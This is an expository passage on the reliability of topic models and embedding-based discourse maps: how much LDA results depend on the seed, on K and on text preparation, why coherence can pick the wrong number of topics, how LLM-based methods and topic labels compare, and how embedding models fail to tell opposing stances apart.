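Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues measured stability and recovery on the same texts in *Quantifying consistency and accuracy of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2025), and extended the study in *Repeatability is not recovery* (2026). They generated the texts by the process LDA assumes, using ten topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. For each of five kinds of topic, they generated 50 corpora of 1,000 documents each. They then fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times at each of several values of K above and below ten.

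The five kinds differ in how a topic spreads its probability over words. In the easiest, each topic uses only its own 100 words, all equally likely. Two kinds follow a Dirichlet distribution, as LDA assumes. The last two use bell-shaped curves, and the researchers expected the wider curve to blur the topics most.

Topic 3 in one fit may correspond to topic 8 in another, so the program first pairs up the topics. It then scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 in three ways. Jaccard overlap compares the ten most probable words, rank-biased overlap also considers their order, and Jensen-Shannon similarity compares the probabilities of all 1,000 words. Each corpus ends up with a mean similarity m and a variance v across its fits. Ideally m is 1 and v is 0, and the instability measure is the distance from that ideal:

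instability = √((1 − m)² + v²).

A mean of 0.9 with a variance of 0.01 gives an instability of 0.10. In practice, the mean affects instability much more than the variance does. If every comparison scores 0.5, instability is 0.50, and if half of them score 1 and half score 0, it is only 0.56. A middling value could therefore come from a program that is always half right or from one that is completely right half the time and completely wrong the rest.

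Repeatability is how closely the later fits match the first one, and recovery is how closely all the fits match the true topics. The table shows which match was closer when K was set to ten, the true number of topics.

| Kind of topic | Top ten words | Top words in order | All probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared words | the truth, slightly | the truth | each other |
| Dirichlet, sparser | each other | each other | each other |
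| Dirichlet, less sparse | each other | each other | each other |
| Narrow bell curve | each other, slightly | about equal | each other |
| Wide bell curve | each other | each other | each other |

In 12 of the 15 comparisons, the fits matched each other more closely than they matched the true topics. Some of this gap is unavoidable because all 50 fits use the same 1,000 documents. If a word happens to occur more often in them than its true probability implies, every fit will overestimate that probability. This may be why the full word probabilities were off even for topics with no words in common. It is slightly puzzling that the fits recovered those topics' top ten words well, because all 100 words are equally likely and the true top ten therefore depends on how the program handles ties.

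The Dirichlet topics are also much more repetitive than real ones. With the settings that Magsarjav and colleagues gave in 2025, two words drawn from the same topic would be the same word about 91 per cent of the time in the sparser version and 50 per cent in the other. In the sparser version, most of a topic's true top ten words hardly ever occur, so no program could rank them reliably. In other respects, the simulated documents are easier for LDA than real comments, because they have no grammar and don't quote opponents in order to disagree. If separate runs can produce the same wrong answer under these conditions, an analyst of real comments has little reason to treat agreement between runs as proof.

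Repeatability was more useful for choosing K. For every kind of topic except the wide bell curve, instability between fits had a minimum, a plateau or a noticeable change near K = 10. A minimum suggests a particular K, but a plateau that starts at ten suggests only that fewer than ten is too few. However, these corpora contained ten real topics, and repeatability doesn't help choose K when opinion is spread evenly.

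Granese, Villata and Bouveyron (2026), in *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence*, avoid LDA's assumptions by building test documents from real sentences. For a 20-sentence document with a 60 per cent main topic and two minor ones, they would take 12 sentences from an article on the main topic and four from articles on each minor topic. Each sentence is labelled with its article's topic, even if the sentence itself doesn't fit it. One of their documents includes an actor's remark, "It's what I want to do for the rest of my life", which could appear in articles on many topics.

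### Why coherence can favour too few topics

Many analysts choose K by coherence, a score for how often a topic's top words occur together. Magsarjav and colleagues tested a common version, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which scores two words a and b as

NPMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b).

Here p(a) is the share of short stretches of text, ten words long in this study, that contain the word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If "start-ups" appears in 2 per cent of stretches, "cost" in 5 per cent and both in 1 per cent, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the score is 0.5. Unrelated words score 0, and words that only appear together score 1. The program averages the scores for pairs of words in each topic's top ten, then averages the results across topics.

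When the simulated topics shared no words, coherence peaked at the correct K of ten. For the sparser Dirichlet topics, coherence generally fell as K rose, so an analyst looking for the highest score would have chosen too few topics. For the less sparse Dirichlet topics and the narrow bell curve, it rose slightly at first, then declined from around ten onward.

Coherence can favour a small K because the formula doesn't penalise merging two real topics. Suppose the comments on AI licences contain one topic about licence fees and another about legal costs. If the program merges them, the top ten words will be the most common ones from both, such as "cost" and "pay", which occur together throughout the corpus. If it separates them, it has to fill two lists of ten, and the rarer words further down may seldom appear together. Every topic counts equally in the average, so a few weak lists can give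 a correct division a lower score than a merged one. For example, five broad topics that each score 0.20 average 0.20, while ten correct topics average only 0.14 if six score 0.20 and four score 0.05.

On real texts the error went in the other direction. Magsarjav and colleagues also fitted LDA to the 20 Newsgroups collection, over 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, 50 times at each K from 13 to 28. Coherence kept rising and was highest above K = 20. The two instability measures based on top words were lowest near 20, while the measure based on all probabilities was lowest at 13, the smallest K tested. An analyst could have defended 13, 20 or more than 20 topics, depending on the score used.

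The bias is also inconsistent, so analysts can't correct for it. In simulations that imitate real corpora, selecting by another coherence score typically gave two topics when there were 12, but about 80 when there were 70. Coherence is still a reasonable check on whether people can make sense of a topic's word list, but it is a poor guide to how many topics a debate contains, and it doesn't take into account which comments the program grouped together.

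### Neural models against LDA

By 2022, researchers had published many neural topic models, which use neural networks to estimate topics, and most claims that these models improved on LDA were based on coherence. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, reviewed 35 papers proposing such models. None had compared the models' stability, and only six had compared their topics with human categories.

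Hoyle and colleagues made both comparisons on two corpora that people had labelled by hand. Bills contains 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress, with 21 broad labels and 114 narrow ones. Wiki contains 14,000 Wikipedia articles, with 45 broad labels and 279 narrow ones. They tested four neural models and MALLET, an established program for fitting LDA, with two vocabulary sizes and with K at 25, 50, 100 and 200. Because an analyst rarely knows the best settings, they ran each model ten times for every combination of corpus, vocabulary size and K, choosing the other settings at random, for a total of 800 runs.

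MALLET was clearly more stable than the neural models. With 50 topics and the larger vocabulary, the average distance between the word lists of two runs on Bills was 0.33 for MALLET and 0.55 to 0.81 for the neural models, on a scale where 0 means identical. Some of that difference may matter little to readers. One neural model repeatedly produced a weather topic, but its top words changed from "storm" and "hurricane" in one run to "convection" and "landfall" in another. An analyst would probably have called both "weather".

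The ranking of documents within topics changed much more than the words did. In the same comparison, MALLET's distance for this ranking was 0.80, against 0.83 to 0.97 for the neural models. This measure gives most weight to the highest-ranked documents, so it may exaggerate how much the groups as a whole changed. But analysts often read these documents, or pass them to a language model, when they name a topic. Complete groupings vary too. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports that no two of 100 LDA runs on a news corpus with seven annotated categories grouped the articles identically.

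MALLET also matched the human labels best in most cases, though by a smaller margin. With 50 topics, its adjusted Rand index against the narrow labels was 0.34 on Bills and 0.32 on Wiki, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for the best neural model. With 200 topics, a neural model scored higher on each corpus. Sensible fixed settings narrowed the gap, but MALLET was still more stable and matched the labels better in most cases.

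Hoyle and colleagues then combined each set of ten runs by pooling all the topics, clustering those with similar words and documents, and averaging each cluster. In 97 per cent of 400 comparisons, the combined result matched the human labels better than the median run did, and it always beat the worst run. This is a substantial benefit for an analyst who has no labels to show which run is best. But averaging does not remove a mistake that most of the runs share, and the simulations suggest that such mistakes are common.

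### Whether language models have changed the ranking

LDA continued to do well against embedding-based methods. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) asked people to name a topic after reading some of its documents, and to judge how well other documents fitted that name. On Wiki, people's judgements agreed more closely for MALLET's LDA topics (0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) than for BERTopic's (0.57). On Bills the scores were 0.31 and 0.32. These results support the paper's conclusion that LDA does at least as well as newer methods, but with only eight topics per model on each corpus, they don't support a much stronger claim.

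Methods that give a language model a larger role have since moved ahead on these corpora. Raffel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TopicMerge*, propose a program that divides the corpus into 80 small clusters and then asks a language model which ones to merge. They compared it with nine other methods by how well each recovered the broad labels. Their adjusted Rand indices include:

| Method | Main approach | Bills | Wiki |
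|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | word counts | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTopic | embeddings | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FASTopic | embeddings | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| TopicGPT | language model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| LiSA | language model | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| TopicMerge | embeddings and language model | 0.42 | 0.71 |

TopicMerge now ranks first, but LDA still beats BERTopic, the program behind many current discourse maps. TopicMerge's lead depends on the number of starting clusters. When Raffel and colleagues started with 40 clusters instead of 80, its score on Wiki fell from 0.71 to 0.57, below LDA's. Replacing its language model with a newer one left both scores unchanged.

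There are two reasons to expect weaker results on a new debate. TopicMerge's prompts include two or three example labels from the dataset, which indicate how broad the topics should be, and Raffel and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have seen the benchmarks in training. Such exposure could matter a lot. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to list the topics in Bills without showing it any documents, and over 95 per cent of its answers were among the official labels.

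They also had a language model write 2,000 summaries of imaginary science fiction stories around 16 themes. GPT-4 could not guess any of the themes in advance. TopicGPT produced only four topics for the stories and scored 0.14, against 0.18 for LDA. It also trailed LDA on Bills, scoring 0.23 against 0.27, whereas Raffel and colleagues found the reverse order. The two teams used different numbers of bills, so the ranking of methods can depend on how researchers set up the test, even on a standard benchmark.

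Li and colleagues got their best result on Bills, 0.45, with their own system, in which people approved or corrected a language model's suggested topics for about 50 documents. On the science fiction stories, the system only matched LDA.

How well a method appears to do also depends on the score. Purity is the share of documents that carry the most common label in their group, and a program can raise it just by making more groups. In the same study, a version of TopicGPT that ran on a small language model split Bills into 317 topics. It had the highest purity of any method, 0.75, and the lowest adjusted Rand index, 0.09.

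### Human labels are one grouping among several

A program can score low against human labels without having failed. Raffel and colleagues use 15 labels for the Wikipedia articles, whereas the 2022 comparison used versions with 45 and 279, and none of these is the one true K. If each of 15 equal-sized groups splits into three equal parts, a program that recovers the 15 groups perfectly will score only 0.48 against the 45 parts. The choice of labels can therefore affect the score more than the choice of method.

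Newsgroup names have a similar problem, because they record where people posted. One group can cover several subjects, and a reader could reasonably merge others, such as the separate groups for PC and Mac hardware. Magsarjav and colleagues therefore treat the 20 names as a reference point and claim to measure recovery of the true groups only in their simulations.

The larger gap for discourse maps is that all these labels name subjects, such as "health", so the tests provide no evidence on whether programs recover factions. If both parties sponsored bills on the same mix of subjects, a program that sorted those bills perfectly by subject would score about zero against the sponsors' parties, even though both groupings would be correct.

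## Experiments that vary text preparation, random seed and number of topics

Most public debates have no known groups to check a topic model's results against, but researchers can still take one set of texts, change a single choice and see how the result changes. Sometimes only the topics' word lists change, which mainly affects whoever has to name the topics. Sometimes documents move from one group to another. Most seriously, the conclusion can change, for example from "companies copy standard wording" to "companies write about their own situation". Most experiments measure changes in the word lists, which are the easiest to compare, and only a few test whether a choice changes the conclusion.

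### Text preparation

Before fitting a topic model, analysts usually delete rare words, assuming that a word found in very few documents can't affect the result much. Chuang, Roberts and colleagues tested this assumption in *TopicCheck*, using 2,398 news reports about the rise of China from a collection they had built to compare Western and Chinese media. Their default settings cut the vocabulary from about 20,000 words to 1,481. They then removed more rare words in nine further steps, down to 124 words, and ran the model six times at each setting.

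A topic about the Communist Party appeared at every setting. A topic about the Beijing Olympics appeared consistently when the vocabulary had 1,481 or 904 words, but disappeared at 634. A Hong Kong topic appeared only in some runs, and its content shifted from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau together under mild filtering to Hong Kong's own status under heavier filtering, with terms such as "one country two systems". Two analysts with the same articles could therefore have written about Hong Kong as one of several disputed territories or as a constitutional question.

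Few analysts would delete as many as 124 words, but the Olympics topic disappeared long before that point. A separate limitation is that Chuang and colleagues matched topics by their word probabilities and gave every deleted word a probability of zero. A topic that lost its most typical words would therefore look new even if it still covered the same articles. The word lists clearly changed, but it is unknown how many articles changed groups.

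Gad, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When methods matter*, tested two other preparation steps on the risk sections of 1,992 annual reports by large UK companies from 2018 to 2022. In one experiment they joined 533 common phrases, so that "risk management" counted as a single word. In the other they applied stemming, which cuts words back to a root so that "runs" and "running" count as the same word. Stemming shrank the vocabulary from 3,029 words to 1,709. After each change they fitted LDA with 35 topics, had GPT-4o name the topics from their top ten words, and asked it which old and new names meant much the same.

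Nine of the 35 original topics had no counterpart after the phrases were added, and four had none after stemming. The two steps also had opposite effects on readability. Gad and colleagues added an unrelated word to each topic's word list and asked GPT-4o to find it. GPT-4o identified the word for 57 per cent of the original topics, 71 per cent of the topics with phrases and 43 per cent of the stemmed topics.

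Text preparation may not explain the loss of nine topics out of 35, because each version was fitted with only one random seed. In a separate check, Gad and colleagues fitted a similar 35-topic model 46 times, changing only the seed, and treated two topics as the same if they shared at least six of their top ten words. On average, only 25 of the 35 topics in one run had a match in another, so changing the seed alone can make about ten topics disappear.

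The two counts are not strictly comparable, because one is based on topic names and the other on words, and two topics could easily have similar names while sharing only four or five words. We can't determine from this experiment how many of the nine topics disappeared because of the phrases. That would require running both versions with many seeds and scoring them in the same way.

### Random seed

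The seed determines which of LDA's many local optima the program reaches. According to Chuang and colleagues, a group that includes the political scientists Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, those three found that the differences between these solutions can lead to contradictory conclusions. They also noted that the solution with the best statistical fit is not necessarily the one that sorts the texts most usefully, so an analyst can't reliably find the most useful solution by running the program many times and keeping the one with the highest score.

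Chuang and colleagues took 50 runs from that work, all on the same 13,250 political blog posts and differing only in the random seed. Their tool, TopicCheck, matches each topic with at most one topic from every other run. It leaves a gap where no topic is similar enough, because forcing a match would hide the differences between runs that the tool is designed to find.

Topics about Barack Obama and John McCain appeared in all 50 runs, and one about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan appeared in 49. Topics about the economy varied more. Half of the runs produced one broad topic, and the others produced a topic on taxes, a topic on the financial crisis, or both. No run produced all three, which suggests that the program settled on one of two distinct solutions.

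A reader would probably not be misled by either version of the economy topic. Topics on global warming and women's rights are more worrying because they appeared in some runs and not in others. Every run used the same blog posts, so the runs without a global warming topic must have assigned the words about it to other topics. A map made from one of those runs would show no environmental group, and a reader could reasonably conclude that few bloggers cared about the subject.

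Topics tied to particular events seem especially likely to vary between runs. Chuang and colleagues also compared 32 runs on captions from more than 200,000 hours of television news. Weather, finance and advertisements for prescription medicine came up consistently, while a topic on Russia, its conflict with Ukraine and the Sochi Olympics appeared less often. The researchers suggest that the vocabulary of an unfolding event may be less stable. If so, a topic model of a debate about a new bill or a recent accident needs more runs than a model of a long-standing debate.

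*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, which is closer to AI policy, fitted LDA with 18 topics to some 270,000 Reddit posts and comments for its main analysis and dropped one topic as incoherent. It then repeated the fit with five more seeds and paired the topics of every two runs to maximize total overlap. Even so, the mean Jaccard overlap between paired word lists was only about 0.34, which means they had about half their words in common, just short of the six in ten that Gad and colleagues required for a match.

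The study acknowledges that its 17 themes describe the run with seed 42, but adds that the themes are more stable than the exact words. This is plausible, because two lists about plagiarism detectors could share only half their words and readers would still give them the same name. But the seed check compares only coherence scores and word lists, not which posts belong to which theme. The largest set of themes, on academic integrity, accounts for 37 per cent of the corpus, and the check does not show whether another seed would put that figure at 30 or 45.

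Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, measured the effect on documents without comparing words. They fitted LDA to 24,378 album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, using ten seeds at each of nine values of K between 5 and 1,000. For a sample of 1,000 reviews, they calculated how much the topic mixtures of each pair differed, which gave a table of distances for each run. They compared these tables by Procrustes distance, which shifts, rotates and rescales one structure to fit another as closely as possible and then measures the remaining mismatch. Identical structures score 0, while comparisons between LDA and random numbers scored between 0.92 and 1.

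| Topics (K) | Average mismatch between seeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 |

The seed mattered most with five topics and least with 200. Agreement between runs also varied most with five topics, with some pairs of runs producing similar structures and others quite different ones. This fits the reasoning behind Greene and colleagues' stability check, which is that the program has to merge subjects arbitrarily when given too few topics and split them arbitrarily when given too many.

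Stine and Deitrick used album reviews, and a model of a debate with two sharply separate subjects might well be stable at a small K. Still, a map for policy readers usually has only a handful of groups, because that is what fits on a page, and single runs were least trustworthy at the small values of K that Stine and Deitrick tried.

### Number of topics

The same measure can compare models with different numbers of topics. Stine and Deitrick found an average mismatch of 0.27 between runs with 100 topics and runs with 200, compared with 0.26 between seeds at 100 topics and 0.25 between seeds at 200. Doubling the number of topics therefore changed the relations between reviews hardly more than changing the seed did. An analyst who only wants to find similar documents could use either number, but models with 5 topics and 500 topics may sort the reviews quite differently.

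*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* reports another kind of stability, in the ranking of coherence scores. The study used 18 topics, chosen by coherence, which proved an unreliable guide to K in tests on texts with known topics. In a check with six seeds, 18 narrowly stayed first, with an average coherence of 0.507, against 0.493 for 15 topics and 0.488 for 20. The paper says that this order held across seeds but reports only the averages, and the lead over 15 topics is about as large as the typical variation between seeds. The main analysis had a coherence of 0.528, which is 0.021 above the average for 18 topics, a bigger difference than the one between 18 and 15. The check also left out the nearest alternatives, 17 and 19.

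The study also ran BERTopic six times, requesting every number of topics from 10 to 15. Five of the runs produced exactly the same five topics, and the request for 12 produced 11. The study interprets the five as natural clusters, but the runs agreed because the requested number had no effect. In the study's pipeline, that number only matters if HDBSCAN forms more clusters than requested, in which case some are merged. HDBSCAN had found six, one of which did not survive as a topic, so there was nothing to merge. HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, which does affect the result, was the same in all six runs. It is unclear why requesting 12 topics changed the clusters.

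Two annotators in the study reviewed the topics assigned to 583 posts and corrected them where necessary. They agreed on the topic for 43 per cent of posts. Agreement rose to 62 per cent when the researchers sorted the topics by hand into five broader themes, and the researchers sensibly base their interpretation on those themes. This doesn't conflict with Stine and Deitrick's result for K = 5, because fitting 18 topics and then combining them by meaning is a different procedure from fitting LDA with five topics. However, nobody has tested whether the combined themes are more stable across seeds.

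### How 35 topics and 100 topics led to opposite conclusions

Gad and colleagues examined how the choice of K, the number of topics, affects a conclusion that matters to a regulator. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting in the UK, has long worried that risk sections are boilerplate, meaning standard wording that would suit almost any company. If they are, the mix of topics in a company's report should hardly change from year to year, whereas it should shift if companies tailor their reports to changing circumstances.

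For each topic, Gad and colleagues divided the variation in how much space it took up in reports into three parts: lasting differences between industries, lasting differences between companies in the same industry, and change within a company over time. They averaged the results across topics, first for a model with 35 topics and then for one with 100.

| Source of variation | 35 topics | 100 topics |
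|---|---|---|
| Between industries | 25% | 5% |
| Between companies in an industry | 48% | 20% |
| Within a company over time | 27% | 75% |

In the 35-topic model, nearly three quarters of the variation is permanent, which suggests that the regulator is right to worry. Results from the 100-topic model suggest instead that companies actively update what they write. Both models describe the same reports and scored well on the usual measures. Gad and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the calculation with a different statistical method.

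An invented example shows how splitting a topic can reverse the result. A water company and a bank each publish two reports. The figures are the shares of each report's words that are about flooding and about drought.

| Report | Flooding | Drought | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water company, year 1 | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Water company, year 2 | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Bank, year 1 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
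| Bank, year 2 | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Suppose the model has only one topic for both subjects. In both years, the water company's share is 20 per cent and the bank's is 4 per cent. Neither share changes, so the within-company variation is zero and the reports look like boilerplate.

A finer model has separate topics for flooding and drought. On flooding, the water company averages 10 per cent and the bank 2 per cent, so each is 4 points from the overall average of 6, and the variance between companies is 4² = 16. Within the water company, the share moves 8 points either side of its average, which gives 64. Within the bank it moves 1 point, which gives 1. The average of the two is 32.5. The within-company part is therefore

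32.5 / (32.5 + 16) = 67 per cent.

The figure for drought is the same. Splitting the topic raised the within-company part from 0 to 67 per cent, even though the text of the reports did not change.

This happens because the variance of a sum depends on whether its parts move together:

variance(A + B) = variance(A) + variance(B) + 2 × covariance(A, B).

When the water company writes more about flooding, it writes less about drought, so the covariance within companies is negative and the changes cancel out in the broad topic. The company that writes more about flooding overall also writes more about drought, so the covariance between companies is positive and the broad topic exaggerates the lasting difference between them, from 16 for each subject to 64 for the two together. A model with broad topics therefore hides shifts between subjects and exaggerates lasting differences between companies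 or industries.

The topics seem to have split by subject. A model with 50 topics had one for health and safety, while the 100-topic model had separate ones for students, public transport and workplaces, among others. Topics about credit risk went from five to 14. Because each topic counts equally in the average, those 14 narrow topics have more influence on the result than the five broad ones had. If the finer topics had instead mainly separated one industry's language from another's, the lasting differences would have grown.

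On this reading, both conclusions can be true, because a company may worry about the same broad risks every year and still change which floods, lawsuits or suppliers it describes. It would be a mistake to publish either percentage as a fact about UK risk reporting without saying how broad the topics were.

The 75 per cent could also partly reflect noise and near-duplicate topics. The within-company part is whatever remains after the lasting differences, so it includes noise. After filtering, a report contributed on average about 32 words to each topic in the 35-topic model and about 19 in the 100-topic one, and shares based on fewer words vary more by chance. Gad and colleagues also found four topics about banks and loans in the 35-topic model that were hard to tell apart, and a 100-topic model could contain many more. If a bank rewords a paragraph slightly, its words can move from one such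 topic to another. If "flooding" and "drought" in the table above were two topics about the same thing, the result would still be 67 per cent.

Change over time is also an imperfect sign of tailoring. The reports cover 2018 to 2022, when nearly every company added Brexit and the pandemic to its list of risks. A company could add to the within-company variation just by pasting in a standard paragraph about Covid in 2020. A company that wrote a careful account of its only factory and repeated it every year would not add to the variation, even though the account was tailored. Adding topics to the model would not help to separate these cases, but reading a sample of the reports would.

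The two models also differed in vocabulary. The 35-topic model left out words that occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of reports or more than 50 per cent, while the 100-topic model used limits of 1 and 70 per cent. The larger model therefore used up to 7,228 different words, compared with 3,029 for the smaller one. This comparison cannot show how much of the rise from 27 to 75 per cent came from the extra topics and how much from the extra words. K probably accounts for much of it, given how the arithmetic works, but a clean test would use one vocabulary and several values of K between 35 and 100.

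The number of topics also affected which risks companies seemed to ignore. Gad and colleagues listed 36 kinds of risk from the regulator's guidance and checked which ones appeared as topics. The 50-topic model contained 24 of them and the 100-topic model 27, and neither properly captured human rights or cybersecurity. They conclude that UK risk reporting has gaps "regardless of analytical granularity". But their best LDA model on this measure had 400 topics and covered 35 of the 36 risks, and several BERTopic models covered all of them, which suggests that granularity does matter. More topics give more chances of a match, so high coverage doesn't prove that companies discuss a risk such as human rights at any length, but a missing topic is also poor evidence that they don't discuss that risk.

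Gad and colleagues planned 120 LDA models with different settings and ranked the usable ones on five measures. The top-ranked model had 25 topics on one measure, 35 on another, 50 on a third and 400 on the other two, so standard scores could not settle which model to use.

### Four sets of names for the same topics

Gad and colleagues also kept the topics fixed and varied only their labels. They took one LDA model with 35 topics and labelled each topic four times, using its top ten words. The four sets of labels came from one researcher working alone, three researchers working together, GPT-4o with a plain prompt, and GPT-4o with a detailed prompt that two of the researchers had refined over several rounds.

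| Some of the topic's words | One researcher | Three researchers | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tax, global, laws, bribery | Tax compliance | International tax compliance | Global taxation & anti-bribery laws | Global anti-bribery & corruption risks |
| department, measures, accounting, fraud | Regulatory compliance & implementation | Operations & compliance | Compliance & implementation of accounting measures | Accounting fraud risk management |
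| stage, bank, scenarios, models | Scenario analysis | Banking | Banking risk assessment & IFRS compliance | Banking risk scenario analysis |
| clients, software, platform, recruitment | Client solutions | Undefined | Client management & software solutions | Client relationship & revenue risks |

Many topics, such as pensions and energy, got much the same name each time, but others did not. The researchers named one topic as tax, while GPT-4o with the detailed prompt named it as bribery, although "tax" is the first word on the topic's list and "bribery" is the tenth. The regulator's guidance treats tax and bribery as separate kinds of risk, so a change of name alone could move the topic from one kind to the other and could affect a conclusion.

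Gad and colleagues prefer the detailed prompt because its labels are richer and draw on expert knowledge. The labels are more specific, but nobody checked them against the reports, so it is hard to know whether they are more accurate. "Accounting fraud risk management" sounds alarming for a topic whose other words include "department", "units" and "approved". The prompt also stated that the texts were about risks, requested labels that reflected the specific risk, and gave two examples ending in "Risks". It is therefore unsurprising that a topic about directors, chairmen and meetings was labeled "Board governance & remuneration risks".

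When Gad and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o labelling with 30 seeds, the names stayed very similar in meaning. The labelling is therefore repeatable, but a prompt that pushes every name in one direction will do so with every seed.

### A finding that held for other numbers of clusters

Some findings depend much less on K. Freyaldenhoven (*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write a 500-word description of the economy of each of 363 US metropolitan areas, turned the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into five clusters with k-means. The clusters made intuitive sense, with names such as "Sunbelt growth" and "energy and resource extraction". Freyaldenhoven then fitted a model that predicts each area's employment from its level in the previous two years, letting the strength of that link differ between clusters. Employment behaved differently across the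 clusters, and this remained true with other numbers of clusters.

Part of the reason is that the finding requires only that areas in the same cluster behave somewhat alike. Cutting a continuum into four, five or eight pieces can achieve that, so the US need not have exactly five kinds of local economy. Freyaldenhoven proves that k-means can keep to a true grouping if the groups are compact and far enough apart, but reports that the metropolitan data do not meet this condition and does not claim to have found real types. Depending on the embedding, between 77 and 90 per cent of the variation remained within the five clusters.

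A claim about factions, such as "these 91 organisations form a bloc", depends on a stable boundary, because the boundary determines which organisations are in the bloc. By contrast, "areas with similar descriptions have similar employment patterns" can still be true if the boundary moves.

The employment figures allow a comparison with data from outside the texts, which the topic models of blogs and annual reports lacked. But this comparison may be less independent than it looks, because a language model that describes an area as part of the growing Sunbelt probably already draws on information about how employment there changed.

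## Experiments that vary the embedding model and the map layout

Researchers can also swap the embedding model or the method that compresses the embeddings while keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed. The embedding model matters most when a map is supposed to show who disagrees with whom, because most embedding models are poor at separating opponents who talk about the same thing.

### What embedding models learn to treat as similar

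Developers usually train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) describes the standard method, which moves the embeddings of the two texts closer together and moves the question's embedding away from those of the other passages in the same batch. If those other passages are about recipes and football, the model can pick out the right passage by its subject alone. This training gives little reward for telling a supporter of licences from an opponent.

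Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, split the similarity between two texts into two parts:

similarity = part due to stance and values + part due to everything else.

"Everything else" includes subject, vocabulary and style. The first commenter wants licences despite their cost, and the opponent repeats most of that comment but ends with "so drop the plan". With invented numbers, the stance part of their similarity might be −0.05 and the rest 0.90, for a total of 0.85. A third person agrees with the first commenter in different words, writing, "Powerful systems should need approval before release." Here the parts might be 0.05 and 0.70, for a total of 0.75. The opponent is then closer to the first commenter than the ally is, even though the stance part is negative for the opponent and positive for the ally.

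Length can make this worse. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared how several models handled negated sentences and slightly altered ones. Some models placed the negated sentence closer to the original than they placed the altered one, and the difference was harder to detect in longer sentences. This is probably because a single "not" makes up very little of a long text. If so, it would be even harder to detect in a two-page consultation response.

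### Tests with opposing positions on one subject

Blair and colleagues measured the problem on 11 datasets from online deliberations, in which 1,462 people wrote their own views and rated other statements. Each test took one person's text and two statements, and checked whether the embedding placed the statement the person preferred closer to their text. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

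They also had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts to produce 875 harder tests. One rewritten version kept the opinion and changed the wording, while the other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion.

| Embedding model | Correct on real statements | Correct on rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65% | 48% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60% | 27% |
| BGE-large | 59% | 6% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 58% | 8% |

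The model in the bottom row, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* used for its map, placed the reversed opinion closer in 92 per cent of the rewritten cases. These cases are deliberately extreme, and few people write like that, but someone who edits a campaign's template letter, or quotes a proposal at length before rejecting it, produces fairly similar text.

The results on real statements are more representative, and they are not much better than guessing. A perfect score is unrealistic because people's ratings also depend on things they never wrote about. The embeddings do contain some signal. In the datasets with yes-or-no votes, people approved of the fifth of statements closest to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant fifth. Blair and colleagues argue that most of this signal arises because people who share a stance often share a vocabulary.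 A map of such a debate can look right because it groups people by vocabulary, but it will fail when both sides use the same terms, as supporters and opponents of AI licensing largely do.

The embedding contains information about stance, but this information has little influence on the distances. Blair and colleagues kept sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn which combinations of the numbers in its embeddings predicted agreement. Distances based on those combinations were correct for 78 per cent of real statements and 81 per cent of rewritten ones, even though the rewritten texts were not used in the fitting. This method requires votes on the topic, which an analyst who has only consultation responses does not have.

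Without votes, an analyst can use a model retrained for the purpose. Blair and colleagues trained sentence-T5-XL on difficult artificial cases, which raised its score to 80 per cent on rewritten texts but only from 65 to 69 per cent on real ones. After the same training, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 33 and 27 per cent on the rewritten texts, still well below chance. StanceAware-SBERT, an existing model, scored only 59 per cent on real statements despite its name.

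Another approach is to repair the topics after clustering. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026), which analyses company reviews, has a language model check whether a topic contains opposing stances and split it if so. The prompt's examples of opposites include "many vs. few" and "strong vs. weak". These suit reviews of managers, but they might not separate people who agree that licences cost a lot and disagree about whether to have them.

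### Instructing the embedding model

Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text. Sparacino and colleagues tested how well such instructions work in a search task. They gave three models an instruction such as "Find arguments supporting", followed by a claim, and counted how many of the retrieved arguments were on the wrong side.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best of the three models, but 39.7 per cent of its results on one dataset and 33.5 per cent on another had the wrong stance. If a claim has equally many arguments for and against it, a model that always found the right subject but was unaffected by the instruction would score about 50 per cent, so the instruction helped only modestly. Sparacino and colleagues also deleted the words of the query one at a time and measured how much the similarities changed. The words of the claim accounted for 75 per cent of the total change,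 and deleting the word that named the stance made almost no difference.

Further training on wrong-side arguments reduced Qwen's error on the first dataset from 39.7 to 2 per cent. But on another dataset, the share of results about the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent, because the model gave more weight to matching words such as "supports" and less to matching the subject. More varied training examples reversed part of this rise for Qwen. With the two smaller models, the same change brought back many of the wrong-side results.

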